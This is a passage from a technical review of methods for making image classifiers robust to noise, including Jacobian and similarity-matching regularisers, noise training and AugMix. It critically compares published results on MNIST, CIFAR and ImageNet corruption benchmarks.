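The extra loss term on the average output does not directly reduce the scatter of outputs across noisy pictures. In a linear network, the mean output under noise equals the clean output, so the term would only repeat the ordinary loss. Because common losses are convex, the loss of the average output is never larger than the average loss over noisy pictures. A network can therefore have a low loss on the average output and still mislabel many individual noisy pictures.

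Alfadly and colleagues measured robustness as the share of test pictures that keep their predicted label when noise is added, averaged over 30 values of σ from 0 to 0.5. This measure doesn't use the correct labels, so a classifier that gives every picture the same label scores well, as it does on relative CE. To exclude such classifiers, they compared only networks whose clean accuracy was close to that of an ordinary network.

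With LeNet, a small convolutional network, the regulariser gave the same robustness as training with 21 noisy copies of every MNIST digit. On CIFAR-10, the regularised network was twice as robust as the best network trained on noisy copies. With AlexNet, the regulariser improved robustness by about 15% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on CIFAR-100, but the permitted loss of clean accuracy was larger than with LeNet, at 1.7 and 4.8 points respectively.

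The regulariser's advantage over training on noisy copies is probably overstated. For each dataset, Alfadly and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings for training LeNet on noisy copies and 63 for the regulariser (seven values of α and nine of σ), then reported the most robust eligible network from each group. The weakest noise in the copies, σ = 0.125, was stronger than anything in CIFAR-10-C, so they did not try milder noise that might have preserved clean accuracy. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the best network trained on noisy copies was even less robust than the ordinary one, which suggests the settings were poor.

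### Penalising every layer

An ordinary Jacobian penalty looks only at the path from pixels to final scores. Martnishn and Anderson (2026), in *Layer-Wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, penalise the sensitivity of every layer on the way. If layer *l* has weights *W*⁽ˡ⁾ and activation function *a*, applied to the weighted sums *z*⁽ˡ⁾, the Jacobian of its output with respect to the original input follows from the layer before:

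$$S^{(l)}=\mathrm{diag}\big(a'(z^{(l)})\big)\,W^{(l)}\,S^{(l-1)} .$$

The loss includes λ times the sum of ‖*S*⁽ˡ⁾‖_F² over all layers, with λ ≈ 0.003. The full design, ChainzRule, also replaces the usual activation function with a cubic polynomial with learned coefficients.

Martnishn and Anderson describe the computation as equivalent to a standard forward pass, but carrying the whole matrix *S* forward multiplies the work by roughly the number of inputs, which is 784 for an MNIST digit. Hoffman and colleagues' random projection avoids this.

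On MNIST, Martnishn and Anderson measured the length of the gradient with respect to the pixels, but did not test any noise. In their largest ReLU network, the 99th percentile of this length was 3.6 without a regulariser. The layer-wise penalty lowered it to 1.7 and reduced clean accuracy by 0.7 points. Spectral normalisation, which caps the factor by which each layer can stretch its input, lowered it to 0.7 but reduced clean accuracy by 2.1 points. With an ordinary penalty on the input gradient, it was 3.8. Since that penalty is designed to reduce this quantity, its strength was almost certainly set too low for a useful comparison.

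The CIFAR-10 experiment compared two final sections, or heads, on the same type of residual network. One was a standard head with dropout, and the other was the polynomial head with its penalty. Both had about 84% accuracy on clean images. The table gives the averages on CIFAR-10-C over three training runs.

| Noise | Standard head | Polynomial head with penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 39.0% | 44.0% | 5.0 points |
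| Shot | 48.1% | 51.8% | 3.7 points |
| Impulse | 51.1% | 56.9% | 5.8 points |

Over all 19 corruptions the gain was 2.3 points, so the new head helped more with noise than with most other damage. But the gain can't be credited to the penalty alone, because the two heads also differ in activation function, dropout and normalisation, and the experiment didn't include a standard head with the penalty added.

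The gain of five points may also be partly luck. Martnishn and Anderson report *p* = 0.00006 from a test on 57 pairs of accuracies, but those come from only three pairs of networks, each tested on 19 corruptions. A network that does well under Gaussian noise will usually do well under shot noise too, so the 57 pairs aren't independent. Patel and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs for a ResNet-18 under Gaussian noise. With that much variation, three runs can't reliably establish a five-point gain.

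In a follow-up a month later, *DREG*, Martnishn (2026) compared a simplified penalty with dropout, weight decay, spectral normalisation, an input-gradient penalty and no regulariser in 960 training runs. The results don't settle the matter. The paper ranks the methods by "noise robustness", but its noisy version of MNIST has wrong labels on 40% of the training digits and no noise in the pixels. The only noisy inputs were heartbeat recordings. Average accuracy over all datasets ranged from 76.3% with no regulariser to 76.7% with the new penalty.

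### Matching the similarities in a mouse's brain

Another family of regularisers controls which pictures the network represents as similar, instead of penalising the slope. If a network's early layers represent two slightly different pictures as nearly the same, the later layers can hardly tell them apart. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, took the target similarities from brain activity in mice.

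They showed mice 5,100 grey photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Each picture produced a list of responses. The similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their lists, after subtracting the average response, and ranges from −1 to 1.

Neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and most pictures appeared only once. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the responses, and computed the similarities from its predictions, which contain no such random variation. They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify grey CIFAR-10 pictures with the loss

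$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\alpha\,\big[\operatorname{arctanh}S_{ij}^{\text{network}}-\operatorname{arctanh}S_{ij}^{\text{mouse}}\big]^2 .$$

Here *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of pictures *i* and *j*, and the arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1. Each training step used a batch of CIFAR-10 pictures for the first term and a batch of picture pairs from the mouse experiment for the second, which doubled the training time. Training also determined which of five layers to match, usually one near the start.

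At the strongest Gaussian noise tested, accuracy was about 50% with the mouse similarities and about 20% without a regulariser. The mouse similarities slightly reduced accuracy on clean pictures. Similarities shuffled so that they no longer belonged to the right pairs also improved accuracy under noise, though by less, and so did similarities from a layer of VGG-19. Some of the benefit therefore comes from imposing almost any such constraint. Similarities taken straight from the recordings, without the predictive network, also gave a smaller improvement.

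### Replacing the mouse with pixels

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, noticed that the mouse similarities closely follow a much simpler quantity, the cosine between two pictures' pixel values after subtracting the mean. The correlation between this pixel similarity and the predicted mouse similarity is 0.83.

Using pixel similarity directly as the target helped somewhat under Gaussian noise. Rounding it to three levels worked better:

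$$S_{ij}^{\text{target}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S_{ij}^{\text{pixel}}>T\\ -1 & \text{if } S_{ij}^{\text{pixel}}<-T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In practice the targets stop just short of 1 and −1, because arctanh is infinite there. For CIFAR-10, the threshold *T* was 0.8 and the weight α was 10. The network learns to give nearly identical representations to pictures with very similar pixels, and unrelated representations to most other pairs.

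A noisy copy falls well within the first group. If a picture's pixels have a standard deviation of 0.2, adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 gives a copy whose similarity to the original is 0.2/√(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.89. The similarity stays above 0.8 until σ reaches 0.15. Training never includes noisy copies, but a network that has learned the rule from pairs of clean pictures may also apply it to noisy ones.

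Attias and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on grey CIFAR-10 under Gaussian, uniform and salt-and-pepper noise, with seven training runs per setting. Uniform noise adds a number drawn evenly from a fixed interval. The regularised networks were more accurate than ordinary ones under noise, and under Gaussian noise they did about as well as networks trained with mouse data. The same tests on MNIST showed a similar trend, whether the pairs to match were digits or small pictures of clothing, and so did tests with Gaussian noise on colour CIFAR-10.

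These gains are partly due to how Attias and colleagues chose α and *T*. They accepted a pair of values only if the regularised network beat the ordinary one on distorted pictures and kept at least 90% of its clean accuracy. The second condition is lenient, since it would let accuracy on clean pictures fall from 90% to 81%.

The method needs few extra pictures. By default, it adds 16 pairs, or 32 pictures, to each batch of 64, but four pairs also work, and as few as 100 different pictures are enough for a noticeable gain. However, on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, it did worse than adversarially trained networks from RobustBench.

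### Protection against fine detail

Both versions of similarity matching protect mainly against high-frequency changes, which vary sharply from one pixel to the next. Attias and colleagues sorted the 15 corruptions of grey CIFAR-10-C by frequency. The regularised networks gained most on the high-frequency group, which consists of the three noises. They gained less on blurs, and on fog and the other corruptions that change large areas smoothly.

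Noise that is independent at each pixel spreads its power evenly over all frequencies, while a photograph has most of its power in the low ones. A network that uses only the lower half of the frequencies in each direction therefore excludes three quarters of the noise variance but little of the picture. This holds for Poisson and salt-and-pepper noise too, apart from the shift in average brightness that salt-and-pepper noise causes.

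Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, measured this preference in a network regularised with mouse similarities. They searched for the smallest change to each image that would alter the network's decision, and found the frequency below which half of the change's power lies. This frequency was 0.44 for the ordinary network and 0.32 for the regularised one, on a scale where 0.5 is a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. For random noise it would be 0.40. The smallest changes that alter a decision therefore have higher frequencies than typical noise in the ordinary network and lower frequencies in the regularised one.

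Another test used hybrid pictures that combined the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. The regularised network switched to the first photograph's label when the hybrid contained only the lowest 37% of that photograph's frequency range, while the ordinary network needed the lowest 53%.

A plain blur works nearly as well, as we would expect if a preference for low frequencies is the main cause. Li and colleagues put a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18, strong enough to lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 90%, and the network became more robust to both corruptions and attacks. This agrees with Cohen and Gilmore's finding that local averaging inside a network gives most of the benefit of their Game of Life layer. A blur that is too strong removes detail the classifier needs.

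A preference for low frequencies doesn't fully explain robustness. A network trained to predict recordings from monkeys also became more robust, although its half-power frequency fell only slightly, from 0.316 to 0.306. Networks trained specifically to handle corruptions did better on CIFAR-10-C than blurred networks with a similar preference for low frequencies.

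## Training on noisy images

The penalties in the previous section make a network less sensitive to changes in its input pixels without training it on noisy images. Noise training adds random noise to some of the training images and leaves their labels and the rest of the training procedure unchanged. It requires negligible extra computation. When the noise is weak, its effect is that of a penalty closely related to the Jacobian penalty.

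### Bishop's result for squared error

Take a network *f* with a single output and a target *y*. Let ∇*f* be the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, and let tr *H* be the sum of its second derivatives, one per pixel, which measures curvature. Expanding *f*(*x* + ε) to second order and averaging the squared error over Gaussian noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big]\approx (f(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2+\sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H .$$

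The middle term is a Jacobian penalty. The last term multiplies the network's error by its curvature and can be negative, so minimising the formula directly could drive the curvature to extreme values. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that only the first derivatives matter for training. Minimising squared error moves the output towards the average target for each input. Near that average, positive and negative errors *f*(*x*) − *y* roughly cancel, which makes the last term close to zero. The remaining penalty is a Tikhonov regulariser, a general name for penalties that favour smooth functions.

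Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, doubt that the cancellation is reliable. If the outputs are too high or too low on average, the last term remains and may reward strong curvature. Their experiments nevertheless support Bishop. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, and the error on clean test digits was 1.82% without a regulariser, 1.66% with weight decay, 1.33% with Gaussian noise and 1.31% with an explicit Jacobian penalty. The last two differ by two digits in 10,000, and on the USPS digits both methods had an error of 4.85%. Combining noise with the penalty lowered the MNIST error to 1.19%.

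### The classification loss under each noise

Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error. Write *L*(*x*) for that loss as a function of the pixels, and let δᵢ be the change that the noise makes to pixel *i*. To second order,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x+\delta)]\approx L(x)+\sum_i \mathbb{E}[\delta_i]\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}+\frac12\sum_i\mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2]\,\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

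The formula leaves out products of changes to two different pixels. These average to zero under Gaussian and Poisson noise and are proportional to *p*² under salt-and-pepper noise. Inserting the mean and mean square of each noise, before clipping, gives the terms that noise training adds to the loss:

$$\text{Gaussian:}\quad \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_i^2}$$

$$\text{Poisson:}\quad \frac{1}{2c}\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_i^2}$$

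$$\text{Salt-and-pepper:}\quad p\sum_i\left(\tfrac12-x_i\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}+\frac p2\sum_i\left(\tfrac12-x_i+x_i^2\right)\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_i^2}$$

Wiemann and colleagues derive the Gaussian and salt-and-pepper versions, and the Poisson version follows from the variance *x*/*c*. The formulas differ in how much they penalise curvature at each pixel:

| Pixel | Gaussian | Poisson | Salt-and-pepper |
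|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | σ²/2 | 0 | *p*/4 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | σ²/2 | 1/(4*c*) | *p*/8 |
| White (1) | σ²/2 | 1/(2*c*) | *p*/4 |

Training with Gaussian noise applies the same penalty at every pixel, whatever its brightness. Poisson noise applies no penalty at black pixels, so a network trained with it on MNIST can still react strongly to the black background. Salt-and-pepper noise penalises curvature twice as heavily at black and white pixels as at mid-grey ones.

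Clipping changes the Gaussian formula for MNIST. It brightens a black pixel by 0.4σ on average, which adds a term proportional to σ instead of σ². This first-order term dominates when the noise is weak.

A penalty on curvature sounds different from a penalty on slope, but for most classifiers the two coincide. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its scores have no curvature except where one linear piece meets the next. Within a piece, all the curvature of the loss comes from the cross-entropy. If *q*ₖ is the predicted probability of class *k* and *J*ₖᵢ is the input Jacobian, then

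$$\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_i^2}=\sum_k q_k\Big(J_{ki}-\sum_j q_jJ_{ji}\Big)^2 .$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the classes' slopes at pixel *i*, weighted by their probabilities. It is never negative, and it ignores changes that raise all the scores equally, which affect no decision. With two classes *a* and *b*, the whole Gaussian penalty becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,q_a(1-q_a)\,\|J_a-J_b\|^2 ,$$

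where the norm is the same one that sets the distance to a flat decision boundary.

Unlike the explicit Jacobian penalty, this weighted penalty almost vanishes for images that the network classifies confidently. Its factor *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.25 when *q* = 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *q* = 0.99. Stronger noise partly offsets this by moving such images into regions where the network's predictions are less confident, but the second-order formula does not include that effect.

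Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the weighted penalty for networks with noise in every layer except the last. They trained some networks on photographs of house numbers with noise, and others with the penalty instead. The test loss followed nearly the same course in both cases, so the penalty accounts for most of what the noise does in small networks. Their version of the penalty keeps the squared slopes but drops the products between classes, which they found to be small, though larger at the pixels than in the later layers.

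### Does salt-and-pepper noise penalise the Jacobian?

Wiemann and colleagues conclude from their expansions that salt-and-pepper noise approximates Jacobian regularisation, while Gaussian noise penalises curvature. Their argument rests on the first-order term, which they bound from above:

$$\sum_i\left(\tfrac12-x_i\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\;\le\;\big\|\tfrac12-x\big\|\,\|\nabla L\| .$$

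The gradient's norm appears only on the right-hand side. Training reduces the left-hand side, which can fall or even become negative while the norm stays large. A true Jacobian penalty, by contrast, never gets smaller as the slope gets steeper.

Salt-and-pepper noise pulls every pixel's average value towards mid-grey, and the first-order term is the change in loss as the picture fades. It is probably positive for most pictures, because a faded picture contains less evidence for its class. But fading is only one of the 3,072 independent directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can change, so a network can be extremely sensitive to fine grain and still have a first-order term of zero.

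The conclusion is partly right, but for another reason. In a ReLU network, the second-order term is a weighted Jacobian penalty, as shown above. Gaussian noise has the same kind of term, but the two noises differ in the fading term and in the weight each pixel receives.

The expansion is also less trustworthy for salt-and-pepper noise than for Gaussian noise. The next Gaussian terms are proportional to σ⁴ and become negligible as the noise weakens. Salt-and-pepper noise always changes an affected pixel all the way to black or white, so the terms of every order are proportional to *p*, and weaker noise doesn't make the second-order formula more accurate. For small *p*, an exact replacement is available. Let *x*⁽ⁱ→⁰⁾ and *x*⁽ⁱ→¹⁾ be copies of the picture with pixel *i* set to black and to white. The added loss is then

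$$p\sum_i\left[\tfrac12L\big(x^{(i\to0)}\big)+\tfrac12L\big(x^{(i\to1)}\big)-L(x)\right].$$

Training with sparse salt-and-pepper noise penalises the errors caused by turning single pixels black or white, summed over the image. This penalty would also detect the sensitivity of a network that thresholds its pixels, which a Jacobian penalty would miss.

Wiemann and colleagues also drop the products between different pixels, arguing that these vanish in large batches. But the average of these products is proportional to *p*² whatever the batch size. At *p* = 0.65, the strongest noise they use, *p*² is 0.42, which is too large to ignore.

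### How strong the noise should be

Early results with noise training were modest, and the choice of settings seems to have been the main reason. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) started with a ResNet-50 that others had trained on clean ImageNet photographs. They trained it further with Gaussian noise on half the pictures in each batch, adding the noise before normalisation and clipping the result. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severities, for their networks and for published networks whose results they measured or quoted. Later paragraphs explain the last four methods.

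| Training | Clean | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Fog | Contrast | 12 corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 29% | 27% | 24% | 46% | 39% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 58% | 59% | 57% | 44% | 39% | 47.1% |
| Gaussian noise, the five test strengths | 76.1% | 67% | 65% | 64% | 45% | 41% | 45.2% |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 45% | 43% | 42% | 54% | 39% | 43.7% |
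| AugMix | 77.5% | 41% | 41% | 38% | 47% | 51% | 50.4% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 65% | 66% | 64% | 44% | 43% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise and painted styles | 74.1% | 62% | 61% | 60% | 55% | 49% | 50.6% |

Training on images with noise of σ = 0.5 roughly doubles accuracy under all three noises and lowers accuracy on clean photographs by 0.2 points. Drawing σ from the five test strengths (0.08 to 0.38) improves accuracy under the three noises further but gives a smaller gain on other corruptions. It is the better choice if the expected noise level is known, while a single larger σ gives broader protection.

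Rusak and colleagues chose σ by accuracy on ImageNet-C itself, which may slightly inflate the results. But a gain of about 30 points is far too large to come from picking the best of nine settings.

The weak-noise formulas no longer describe the training loss at σ = 0.5. After clipping, this noise has a typical length of 135 on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. Rusak and colleagues found that Gaussian noise of length 39 was enough for the ordinary network to mislabel the median photograph. The network therefore trains on pictures well beyond its original decision boundaries, and the noisy pictures act more like new training data than a small penalty.

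Ford and colleagues had earlier trained an Inception network from scratch, adding noise to every image with σ drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.4. Accuracy under Gaussian noise rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.2%. Rusak and colleagues applied their own training method to the same architecture with σ = 0.4. Accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 42.0% to 60.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.1%.

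The recipes differ in three ways at once, because Rusak and colleagues also kept half the images clean and used one fixed σ. They tested one of these differences on the ResNet-50 and found that training from scratch gave worse results than fine-tuning a trained network.

The best σ depends on the test. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has σ = 0.1, so σ = 0.5 is probably too strong there. On MNIST-C, however, Rusak and colleagues again found the best average accuracy near σ = 0.5. Average accuracy rose from 86.9% to 92.4%, and clean accuracy from 99.1% to 99.3%. Half of the average gain came from fog, where accuracy rose from 50% to 91%, probably because clipped Gaussian noise, like fog, turns MNIST's black background grey.

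### How many images need noise

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues varied the share of noisy training images from 0 to 100% in nine steps, training ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for each setting. A small share was enough for Gaussian noise, as it was for salt-and-pepper noise. Adding noise to 5% of the images substantially improved accuracy on noisy test images, which changed little once the share passed about 10%. Accuracy on clean images stayed fairly stable at σ = 0.1 but declined at σ = 0.3 and 0.5 as the share of noisy training images grew.

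A pure penalty would not produce this plateau. If a share *s* of the images has Gaussian noise, the second-order penalty is *s*σ²/2, so raising the share from 10% to 50% should have the same effect as multiplying σ by 2.2. The plateau fits better with Mintun and colleagues' finding that networks learn from rare examples. Ten per cent of the training set is 4,500 noisy images, which is apparently enough for a network with millions of weights to learn to handle noise while still fitting the clean images.

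The study tested each network only on the type of noise used in its training, so making 10% of the training images noisy may not be enough to protect against other types.

Networks trained at σ = 0.5 scored lower on noisy images than those trained at σ = 0.1. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise over-regularised the σ = 0.5 networks, but they tested each network at the noise strength used to train it, so those networks were also tested on much harder images. Testing all the networks at one common σ would separate the two effects.

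### Noise in alternate phases of training

Instead of mixing clean and noisy images, Wiemann and colleagues alternate between them. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and in their standard schedule every fifth epoch uses only noisy images. Switching suddenly to noisy images makes the gradient of the loss jump, which could undo earlier progress. They therefore rescale each noisy update to a fraction *f* of the size of the last clean ones:

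$$\text{scale}=f\cdot\frac{\|\text{average gradient in the last clean epoch}\|}{\|\text{current noisy gradient}\|},\qquad f=0.4 .$$

On CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise on this schedule lowered a wide residual network's clean error from 25.7% to 24.9% and its average error on CIFAR-100-C from 52.6% to 47.5%. With salt-and-pepper noise, these errors were 24.8% and 49.3%. The gains on corrupted images are much larger than the uncertainty. The gains on clean images are less certain, because each clean error has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 points.

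The next table comes from a separate set of runs that varied the number of noisy epochs. Wiemann and colleagues give the average error over all 15 corruptions and over the 12 that aren't noise. The figures for the three noise corruptions were worked out from those two averages by subtraction and are uncertain by about five points.

| Noisy epochs out of 100 | Gaussian: clean error | All corruptions | Noise group | Salt-and-pepper: clean error | All corruptions | Noise group |
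|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.7% | 52.6% | 75% | 25.7% | 52.6% | 75% |
| 10 | 24.9% | 47.5% | 65% | 25.4% | 51.3% | 75% |
| 20 | 25.0% | 46.3% | 60% | 24.9% | 50.4% | 75% |
| 33 | 26.0% | 43.9% | 53% | 25.3% | 49.0% | 75% |
| 50 | 28.3% | 42.3% | 46% | 25.3% | 48.8% | 75% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 50.7% | 46% | 42.0% | 56.0% | 80% |

Wiemann and colleagues chose 20 noisy epochs because they gave the lowest clean error. If robustness to noise is the main goal, 33 or 50 epochs of Gaussian noise are a better choice. With 33, the error on the noise group falls by about 22 points and the clean error rises by only 0.3. Using noise in every epoch does not lower the noise error further, and it greatly reduces clean accuracy. The rescaling also favours clean accuracy. Without it, the standard Gaussian schedule gave a clean error of 27.6% and an average corrupted error of 43.1%.

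Salt-and-pepper training lowered the error on blur, weather and digital damage but not on the noise group, even though that group includes salt-and-pepper noise, probably because the training noise was far too dense. Wiemann and colleagues used values of *p* up to 0.65, while the strongest setting for small test images is 0.07. A network trained on images made up mostly of dots may not have learned to ignore a few dots or a faint grain.

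They also compared alternation with six other schedules, including noise that fades over time and a single switch from clean to noisy images. Alternation gave the highest final accuracy on both clean and noisy images. None of the six schedules mixed clean and noisy images within each batch, which is the method Rusak and colleagues used. Training on noisy images for 20 epochs in 100 uses as many noisy images as making 20% of every batch noisy, so the benefit may come from the share of noisy images rather than the alternation.

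Wiemann and colleagues propose that convolutional networks benefit more from training with salt-and-pepper noise, and vision transformers from training with Gaussian noise. Their ImageNet results fit that rule, but their CIFAR-100 network, which is convolutional, had a lower average corrupted error with Gaussian noise than with salt-and-pepper noise under all five training methods they combined with noise.

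### Training on one noise and testing on another

On photographs, training with Gaussian noise also works well against the other two noises. In the ImageNet-C table, training at σ = 0.5 raises accuracy by 32 points under shot noise and 33 under impulse noise, compared with 29 under Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues also trained with speckle noise, which isn't among the 15 test corruptions, and accuracy rose to 55% under Gaussian noise, 58% under shot noise and 49% under impulse noise.

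The reverse direction is weaker. Wiemann and colleagues trained a vision transformer further with each noise and measured its error on ImageNet-C:

| Further training | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 80.2% | 75.6% | 79.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.2% | 70.8% | 74.4% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 76.7% | 72.1% | 77.5% |

Training on Gaussian noise lowered the error under impulse noise by 5.3 points, while training on salt-and-pepper noise lowered it by 2.2. Gaussian noise changes every pixel by varying amounts, so it may cover more of the changes that the other noises make. A different *p* might have narrowed the gap.

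In an influential earlier study, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) reached the opposite conclusion. They trained networks on particular image distortions and found that robustness to one type of noise did not extend to others. Rusak and colleagues reply that the earlier study used much stronger noise. That explanation is plausible, since heavy salt-and-pepper noise gave no benefit on the noise group in the CIFAR-100 results above, but Rusak and colleagues did not test it by repeating the earlier experiment with milder noise.

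The MNIST-C experiment of Mu and Gilmer also seems to count against transfer. Training on the other 30 corruptions barely improved accuracy under impulse noise and lowered it from 98.26% to 98.06% under shot noise. Training on all 31 corruptions, including the tested noise, gave 97.56% under impulse noise and 97.86% under shot noise, compared with about 99% after training on the tested noise alone. Spreading the training over many corruptions therefore weakens its effect on each.

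The set of 31 contained no plain Gaussian noise, however, and its shot and speckle noises do not change a black background, so training on them cannot teach a network to ignore white dots there. When Rusak and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise, accuracy under impulse noise rose from 96% to 99%, about the level that Mu and Gilmer reached by training on impulse noise itself. At σ = 0.5, Gaussian noise raises 16% of black pixels above mid-grey, or about 100 per digit, so the training images contain many bright dots. Transfer on MNIST therefore seems to depend on whether the training noise changes the background.

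### Fine detail, fog and contrast

Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy on images with noise and many types of blur but lowered it on images with fog or reduced contrast. They attribute both effects to spatial frequency, the scale of detail in an image.

A simple filter shows why. Suppose a photograph has power *S*(ω) at frequency ω, and the noise has the same power *N* at all frequencies. The linear filter that best recovers the photograph multiplies each frequency by

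$$\frac{S(\omega)}{S(\omega)+N}.$$

Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so the filter keeps coarse structure and suppresses fine detail. Training on noisy pictures likewise pushes a network to rely on coarse structure. Fog adds a smooth haze at those same low frequencies, and the network makes less use of the fine edges that would still be visible through it.

Camuto and colleagues also write that noise favours low frequencies, but they use "frequency" to mean how rapidly the network's output varies as its input changes, not the scale of detail in a picture. A network can respond smoothly to its input and still depend on fine detail.

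The effect of noise training on accuracy in fog and at low contrast varies greatly between experiments. The ResNet-50 of Rusak and colleagues lost only 2 points of accuracy in fog and none at changed contrast. Their Inception network improved slightly on both. Adversarial training reduced accuracy far more on ImageNet. In their tests, a published 152-layer network trained this way had 4.6% accuracy in fog, compared with 49.1% for the ordinary version. Their noise training may have had a mild effect because they kept half of each batch clean, so the network still needed fine detail to classify those images well.

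### Patches, consistency and learned noise

Patch Gaussian, which Lopes and colleagues introduced in 2019, protects fine detail by adding noise only inside a randomly placed square. With a mask *M* that is 1 inside the square and 0 outside, the training picture is

$$\tilde x=\mathrm{clip}(x+M\odot\varepsilon).$$

Patch Gaussian adds noise to only part of each training image, so the network can use fine detail in the clean part but has to cope without it in the noisy part. On ImageNet-C, it raises accuracy over ordinary training by 8 points in fog and by 16 to 18 points under the three types of noise. Training with noise over the whole image raises accuracy under noise by nearly twice as much. It is therefore the better choice for a classifier that mainly faces noise, but Patch Gaussian is better for one that also has to handle fog.

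AugMix, published by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues in 2020, adds no noise at all. It applies several short chains of simple operations to a picture, such as rotation, shearing and a reduction in the number of shades, then blends the results with the original. It also uses a consistency loss, which penalises the network for predicting different probabilities for the original and two altered copies. If these predictions are *q*⁰, *q*¹ and *q*² and their average is *m*, the loss is

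$$\tfrac13\big[\mathrm{KL}(q^0\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(q^1\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(q^2\,\|\,m)\big],$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

A consistency loss also works with noisy copies, and the earlier mathematics shows what it then does. For weak Gaussian noise, the expected divergence between the predictions for a picture and its noisy copy is

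$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,q(x+\varepsilon)\big)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\sum_kq_k\Big(J_{ki}-\sum_jq_jJ_{ji}\Big)^2 ,$$

which is the weighted Jacobian penalty again. The loss needs no labels, and its weight can be set separately from σ. It also treats salt-and-pepper noise differently from ordinary noise training. A divergence can't be negative, so the fading term, which can have either sign in the classification loss, now always counts as a penalty.

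On ImageNet-C, AugMix does much better than Gaussian noise training on the non-noise corruptions, but its accuracy under the three noises is 17 to 19 points lower than that of Gaussian noise training with σ = 0.5. The two methods therefore combine well. In Wiemann and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, AugMix lowered the average corrupted error from 52.6% to 36.9%, and adding Gaussian noise in every fifth epoch lowered it to 35.3%. About two thirds of that further reduction came from the noise corruptions, where the error fell from about 46% to 41%.

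Rusak and colleagues went beyond Gaussian noise by training a second, small network to produce the most harmful noise it could. This generator turns normal random numbers into noise one pixel at a time, so the noise at each pixel is independent of the others, and its total length is fixed. Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Update the generator to raise the classifier's loss.
2. Update the classifier on batches that are 50% clean, 30% altered by the current generator and 20% altered by earlier versions of it.
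3. Replace the generator with a fresh one at regular intervals, so that it doesn't settle on one weakness.

Without the earlier versions, average accuracy on ImageNet-C was about 2 points lower, probably because the classifier became less robust to noise it was no longer trained on. The full method raised the length of Gaussian noise needed to mislabel the median photograph from 39 to 137, compared with 75 for training at σ = 0.5. Its advantage on the benchmarks is smaller, and plain Gaussian noise, which is much simpler, gives most of the benefit. The full method averaged 51.1% on ImageNet-C, against 49.4% with plain noise, and both reached 92.4% on MNIST-C.

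The highest scores come from combining noise with changes to the pictures' appearance. Rusak and colleagues added photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings and let the generator produce noise correlated across blocks of 3 by 3 pixels. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose to 52.6%, with gains on snow, frost, fog and contrast over learned noise alone, but clean accuracy fell by 2 points. The leading CIFAR-10-C result of Siedel and colleagues also relied on repainted pictures.

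## Running and judging a comparison of regularisers

Researchers have mostly tested noise training, adversarial training and Jacobian penalties in separate experiments, with different networks, training times and noise levels, so the published accuracies don't show which regulariser works best. To find out, researchers can compare networks that differ only in their regulariser, giving each method the same amount of tuning.

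### The protocol

1. Choose one architecture, optimiser, batch size, number of epochs and set of ordinary image alterations (such as cropping and mirroring), and use them for every method. Record the computing time too, because an epoch of one-step adversarial training takes about twice as long as an ordinary one. Training the unregularised network for twice as many epochs shows whether the extra computation alone would have helped.
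2. Hold back about 5,000 training images for validation, and add a kind of noise that the final test doesn't include. Speckle noise is a good choice on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it would leave the black background unchanged, so it is better to replace a random share of the pixels with random shades of grey.
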